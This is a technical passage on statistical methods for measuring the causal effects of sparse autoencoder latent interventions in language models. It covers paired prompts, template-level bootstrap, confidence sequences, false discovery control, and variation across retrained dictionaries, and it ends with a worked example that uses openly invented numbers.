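If an intervention adds an edit Δ(x) to the activation x, its average effect is

θ = E[F(x + Δ(x)) − F(x)],

where F is the outcome that the rest of the model computes and E is the average over the population of prompts. "The effect of ablating the latent" leaves most of this formula open. The researcher still has to say where the prompts come from, which tokens the edit changes, how strong it is and what F measures.

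Guo and colleagues estimate effects separately for each stratum, their term for a group of prompts with the same task, answer and length. An average over strata depends on their weights, so the weights need to be reported with it. If a latent's effect is 1 on short prompts and 0 on long ones, the average is 0.8 when 80% of the prompts in the population are short and 0.2 when 20% are.

The strength of the intervention can matter even more. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) compared an image classifier with a compressed version of it after swapping parts of their internal states between images. The two networks made the same prediction 98.4 per cent of the time when each unit had a 10 per cent chance of being swapped, and 55.9 per cent of the time when that chance was 50 per cent. Each figure is a good estimate of agreement at its own swap probability.

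In Noël's comparison of retrained SAEs, the token at which a latent was ablated accounted for 67.4 per cent of the variance in measured effects, more than the latent, the SAE and their interaction combined. A token's place in the text and the latent's magnitude there explained almost none of this variance, so a result from the strongest token can't easily be adjusted to represent the others. Averaging over many tokens, ideally chosen without using the SAE, is safer. Of five published ablation studies that Noël audited, only the one by Templeton and colleagues stated the token position, which was a single curated token.

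A confidence statement should also include whether the first token of each text was counted, because models often have unusually large activations there. Including that token changed the explained variance of one public SAE from 0.863 to −3.5.

### Pairing and resampling

Each prompt should serve as its own control. Suppose the log-probability of the right answer varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 2, while the effect of an ablation varies with a standard deviation of 0.5. Running the same 400 prompts with and without the ablation gives a standard error of 0.025 for the mean effect, compared with 0.14 if the ablation is run on 400 prompts and the baseline on 400 different ones.

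The same applies to comparisons between two edits, such as ablation at the reported magnitude and at the refitted one. The researcher should run both edits on the same prompts and compute an interval for the difference, because their separate intervals can overlap even when the effects differ by the same amount on almost every prompt.

Prompts from one template are not independent. If a study uses 20 templates with 50 prompts each, and effects within a template have a correlation of 0.2, the variance of the average effect is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8 times what it would be for independent prompts, so the 1,000 prompts give about as much information as 93 independent ones. Guo and colleagues resample whole strata within each task to form some of their intervals, but they leave inference over clusters of templates to later work.

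A bootstrap can handle this by resampling templates:

1. Draw as many templates as the study has, with replacement, and keep all the prompts that belong to each one.
2. Recompute everything that the study estimated from the whole sample.
3. Average the effects, and repeat from the first step a few thousand times.
4. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the averages as the interval.

The second step depends on how the study corrected the magnitudes. Non-negative least squares on each token uses only that token's activation and the frozen dictionary, so a prompt's refitted magnitudes stay the same however often the bootstrap draws it. The researcher can run those ablations once and store the results. A single multiplier per latent, the reference mean in a mean-ablation, and the maximum in a steering experiment all depend on the whole sample, so they change with every resample, which changes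 the edit too. Rerunning the model thousands of times would take a lot of compute, but the researcher can measure each prompt's effect at a few edit sizes in advance and interpolate.

Treating the multiplier as known makes the interval too short. Suppose an estimated effect of 0.4 has a standard error of 0.03 under that assumption, and the multiplier itself has an independent standard error of 5 per cent. If the output is linear, the full standard error is √(0.03² + 0.02²), or 0.036, which is a fifth larger.

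The bootstrap doesn't remove the winner's curse, even if it repeats the selection of latents, so the prompts should not be ones used to choose the latent.

### Certified Interventional Fidelity

Bootstrap intervals are approximate and assume that the researcher fixed the number of prompts in advance. Asiaee's framework, Certified Interventional Fidelity (CIF), gives guarantees at any sample size when the score from each test lies between known limits, usually 0 and 1.

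For patching, the score is the recovery, (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted), where each term is the model's preference for the right answer on that run. Any value below 0 counts as 0 and any value above 1 counts as 1. Hoeffding's inequality then guarantees that the average over n independent tests is within ε of the population average with probability at least 1 − δ if

n ≥ log(2/δ) / (2ε²).

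This gives 738 prompts for an interval of ±0.05 at 95 per cent confidence, and 18,445 for ±0.01. These numbers are conservative because the formula allows for the most variable scores possible. If the scores had a standard deviation of 0.1, a normal approximation would require only 16 prompts for ±0.05, though it may not be accurate with so few.

The formula isn't valid if a researcher checks the results along the way and stops when they look good. If a latent has no effect and someone computes an ordinary 95 per cent interval at ten evenly spaced points, the chance that at least one interval excludes zero is about 19 per cent. CIF instead uses confidence sequences, which are series of intervals constructed so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every interval in the series contains the true value. A researcher can then check the results after every prompt and stop at any time.

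The simplest sequence assigns a permitted error of 6δ/(π²n²) to the nth look, so the total over infinitely many looks is δ. This makes the interval wider. After 738 prompts it is ±0.109 instead of ±0.05, and reaching ±0.05 takes about 4,170 prompts.

A second kind of sequence adapts to how much the scores vary. For each candidate value m of the true average, a hypothetical gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets on whether the next score will fall above or below m. If m is the true average, the bets are fair, and the gambler's money has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20. The interval contains every candidate for which the money has never reached 20. When scores barely vary, betting against a wrong candidate makes money quickly, so the interval soon narrows.

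Asiaee tested both sequences on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The interventions restored sets of 3 to 13 attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens. Average recovery ranged from 0.959 to 0.972 across the sets. After 2,000 prompts, the simple intervals were about ±0.070 and the betting intervals about ±0.005. For the 13-head set, the betting method established a recovery of at least 0.90 after 102 prompts and at least 0.95 after 357. The simple method needed 1,875 prompts to establish 0.90 and hadn't established 0.95 after 2,000.

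These experiments didn't involve SAE latents, and three details matter for anyone who applies the method to them.

Clipping the score to the range 0 to 1 changes the quantity being estimated. Suppose patching a latent gives a recovery of 0.2 on half the prompts and −0.2 on the other half. The average is 0 before clipping and 0.1 after, so an interval that excludes zero would be correct for the clipped score but misleading about the latent. The change in the right answer's probability needs no clipping because it always lies between −1 and 1. That range is twice as wide as the clipped score's, so the number of prompts Hoeffding's inequality requires for a margin of ±0.05 rises to 2,952.

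The guarantee also requires independent draws. If all 738 prompts come from ten templates, the result applies to new prompts from those templates, but not to other ways of asking the question.

Finally, a Bonferroni correction for 89 latents raises the Hoeffding size for ±0.05 from 738 to 1,636 prompts for each.

CIF also lets a researcher test suspected failures more often without changing the estimand. Suppose the target is the average effect over 100 equally likely latents, and the researcher spends 30 per cent of the tests on one suspicious latent and draws the rest from all 100 as before. That latent now comes up with probability 0.307 instead of 0.01. To keep the weighted average an estimate of the original target, each of its scores gets a weight of 0.01/0.307, or 0.033, and each score from another latent gets a weight of 0.01/0.007, or 1.43.

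This flexibility did not save compute in Asiaee's image-classifier experiments. Ordinary sampling needed a median of 88 tests to show that a poor compressed model fell below a threshold, while a weighted sampler that learned from earlier failures needed 118. Showing that a good model exceeded a threshold took medians of 1,217 and 3,800 tests, respectively. Weighted sampling is more useful for examining failures than for reducing the number of tests.

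Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, bound a language model's average prediction loss using measurements of a version of the model that runs on SAE reconstructions. The bound concerns how much predictive information the whole SAE keeps. They explicitly exclude the causal role of single latents from its scope.

### A sequential test for SAE latents

Khera (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, applies the betting idea directly to latents. For each candidate latent, the method computes a running total, called an e-process, from paired runs with and without the ablation. If the latent doesn't meet the criterion for causal necessity, its expected total never exceeds 1, so a large total is evidence that the latent meets the criterion.

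Khera then uses the e-BH procedure to limit the false discovery rate. With K candidate latents and a target rate α, the procedure finds the largest k for which the k largest totals are all at least K/(kα), and reports the corresponding latents. It is valid under any dependence between latents, which suits SAEs because many latents fire together.

On the same GPT-2 task, the procedure reported 6 of 89 candidates at a 5 per cent rate, so each of the six must have totalled at least 297. Five of the six had published interpretations that fit the task. Knockoffs based on a normal distribution found none, but they test for an association, not for an effect.

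If the output is linear, shrinkage can make such a test miss weak latents, so some of the 83 it left out may still matter. Shrinkage can't create false findings in this case, because a latent that has no effect when fully removed also has none when partly removed.

### Variation between dictionaries

All the intervals so far apply to a single SAE, but many papers describe their result as a fact about the model. A result about the model should still hold if the SAE is retrained.

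Individual latents often don't match between SAEs trained on different amounts of data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs for Gemma 2 2B on less data and compared them with reference SAEs trained on 500 million tokens. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same latent in the reference SAE with a cosine above 0.7.

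| Training tokens | Shared latents, BatchTopK | Shared latents, ReLU with L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 25 million tokens, so a good reconstruction score is no evidence that a particular latent would reappear. Changing only the random seed also has a large effect. Noël cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds share roughly 30 per cent of their latents.

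*Position* (2025) argues that researchers should routinely measure the consistency of latents across training runs, and reports that more consistent latents have more similar explanations. But similar explanations don't guarantee similar ablation effects, so the intervention itself needs repeating.

*A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) repeated a steering intervention with vectors from 15 BatchTopK SAEs, though not on a language model. The researchers spoiled an astronomical model's output by giving it a misplaced outline of a galaxy, then steered the model to restore the output. The SAE edits recovered between 26.0 and 74.7 per cent of the loss, with a median of 52.2. A simple difference between average activations recovered 64.3 per cent, more than 13 of the 15 SAEs did. Because all the edits had the same length and none of the SAEs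 had an L1 penalty, correcting magnitudes would not have narrowed the range across SAEs.

Three of the SAEs, identical except for their random seed, recovered 62.8, 63.9 and 45.5 per cent. Their average is 57.4, with a standard deviation of 10.3. If results vary approximately normally between seeds, a 95 per cent interval for the average over all seeds is 57.4 ± 4.30 × 10.3/√3, or about 32 to 83 per cent. A researcher with only the first SAE might have reported 62.8 per cent with a narrow interval over test images, which would have left out most of the uncertainty about the method.

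Ablating a latent can also have quite different consequences under different SAE families for the same base model. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, found this for latents that respond to a single word, which are the easiest to match between SAEs. With Llama Scope, the word returned to within a factor of two of its original rank among the model's predictions 96 to 98 per cent of the time. They recommend treating the SAE family as an experimental variable. Noël tried to reproduce their method of finding these latents on Gemma 2 2B and found fewer than half as many, but didn't test the causal result.

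Generalising over dictionaries requires a rule for finding the corresponding latent in each one, because an index doesn't identify the same latent after retraining with a new seed. The rule might take the latent with the closest decoder direction, or repeat the selection procedure on each SAE. If an SAE has no matching latent, that is a result to report, because dropping such SAEs would restrict the claim to dictionaries in which the latent reappears.

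Every SAE also has to be run on the same tokens. Noël compared six public Gemma Scope SAEs for one layer, and even in the pair that agreed most, only 48 per cent of matched latents activated most strongly on the same token.

Ghosh and colleagues also describe work by Gerasimov and colleagues in which the latents that changed between seeds clustered in small subspaces that stayed the same. When a latent does not reappear with another seed, it may therefore be worth ablating the group of latents that spans such a subspace and claiming an effect for the group.

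### Identification assumptions

An interval measures how precisely a study has estimated θ. It doesn't establish that θ is the effect of the feature named in the paper's title. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, ask authors to state the assumptions needed to draw that conclusion. Authors would say in the abstract whether the claim is causal and, if so, name the strategy that supports it. They would list the assumptions in a numbered section of the main text, give a test, a sensitivity analysis or a possible refuting result for each, and explain how the conclusions would change if one failed.

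They list four assumptions for SAEs: that the dictionary recovers the directions the model uses, that the latents don't break down into simpler parts, that each latent represents one concept, and that together the latents include every feature that matters causally. As evidence against the first, they cite Leask and colleagues, who found that about a third of the latents in a larger SAE had no counterpart in a smaller one.

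Lin and Liu report that none of 30 papers had a dedicated section on these assumptions. This is weaker evidence of omission than it appears, because the coders worked from titles, abstracts and basic publication details, which can't show whether a paper has such a section. One coder examined the main text of ten papers and found no dedicated section, although six of the ten discussed their assumptions in part. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and don't claim that the sample represents the field.

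The two coders also often disagreed. Their chance-corrected agreement about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions was 0.26, where 1 is perfect. Depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements, 19 or 26 of the 30 papers presented a validation score as if it proved a causal claim.

They answer the objection that interpretability is engineering, not causal science, by saying that papers taking this view can avoid causal language. They accept that a compulsory section could turn into boilerplate, and suggest that reviewers look for assumptions that come with real tests.

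Their comparison with economics is also open to objection. Economists often need strong assumptions because they can't observe the same person both with and without an intervention. Interpretability researchers can run the same prompt with and without an edit, so the claim that this edit changed this output needs almost no assumptions. Asiaee likewise distinguishes between estimating a stated causal quantity and showing that an explanation captures the model's real causal structure, and CIF does only the first.

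The case for disclosure is strongest when a paper uses the effect of an edit to draw conclusions about a feature. For an ablation with refitted magnitudes, this inference assumes that the latent fires where the feature is present, that its direction matches the feature's, and that other latents and the error term don't carry the same information. Testing the first assumption, for example with the sensitivity measure of Tian and colleagues, would be more useful than a general warning that SAEs are imperfect.

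### A constructed example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A researcher has an L1-trained SAE with λ = 0.5 and a latent that fires on the names of countries. She wants to know how much the model relies on this latent when naming capital cities, so she edits it at the last token of the country's name and measures the log-probability of the correct capital. She chose the latent using templates other than the ones in this experiment.

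On one prompt, the target latent is active together with one other latent, and their directions have a cosine of 0.5.

| | Target latent | Other latent |
|---|---|---|
| Reported magnitude | 1.20 | 3.00 |
| Product with the error term, dⱼ·r | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Refitted magnitude | 1.58 | 3.28 |

The two products are close to λ, as they should be for a converged SAE. Refitting raises the target's magnitude by (0.52 − 0.5 × 0.47)/(1 − 0.5²) = 0.38. Ablating the latent lowers the log-probability by 0.30 at its reported magnitude and by 0.42 at its refitted magnitude. A linear response would have given 0.40 at the refitted magnitude, so the response is only slightly nonlinear over this range.

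The researcher repeats both ablations on 400 prompts, 40 from each of ten templates. The latent doesn't fire on 20 of the prompts, and these stay in the averages with an effect of zero. The table shows the average fall in log-probability for each template.

| Template | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported magnitude | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
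| Refitted magnitude | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.33 |

With only ten templates, a percentile bootstrap tends to give intervals that are too narrow. Here it gives about 0.32 to 0.42 for the refitted version. A t interval computed from the ten template averages accounts for the small sample.

| | Average fall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reported magnitude | 0.27 | 0.21 to 0.33 |
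| Refitted magnitude | 0.37 | 0.30 to 0.44 |
| Difference on the same prompts | 0.10 | 0.09 to 0.11 |

The first two intervals overlap, but the paired difference clearly shows that refitting changed the result. Treating the 400 prompts as independent would have made the refitted interval much too narrow. It would have been 0.35 to 0.39 if effects within a template have a standard deviation of 0.2.

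The researcher may claim, "On questions about capitals from templates like these ten, removing this SAE latent's refitted contribution at the country's name lowers the log-probability of the correct answer by 0.37 on average (95 per cent interval 0.30 to 0.44)."

A fall of 0.37 multiplies the probability by about 0.69. To replace "this SAE latent's refitted contribution" with "the model's representation of the country", the researcher would need evidence for the assumptions above and, ideally, similar results from several retrained SAEs.

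### What a paper should report

- The population of prompts, how the researchers sampled it, and the number of independent templates or source texts.
- The exact SAE, whether its training penalised magnitudes, and how many dictionaries the result covers.
- The edit as a formula, with the tokens it changes, its typical length and what happens to the error term.
- The outcome and its units, including any clipping or normalisation.
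- For an L1-trained SAE, the effects at both the reported and the refitted magnitudes on the same tokens, with an interval for their difference.
- How many latents the researchers considered, which prompts they used to choose among them, and whether they looked at results before deciding when to stop.
- The assumptions that connect the edit to the named feature, and a test that could have shown one of them to be false.
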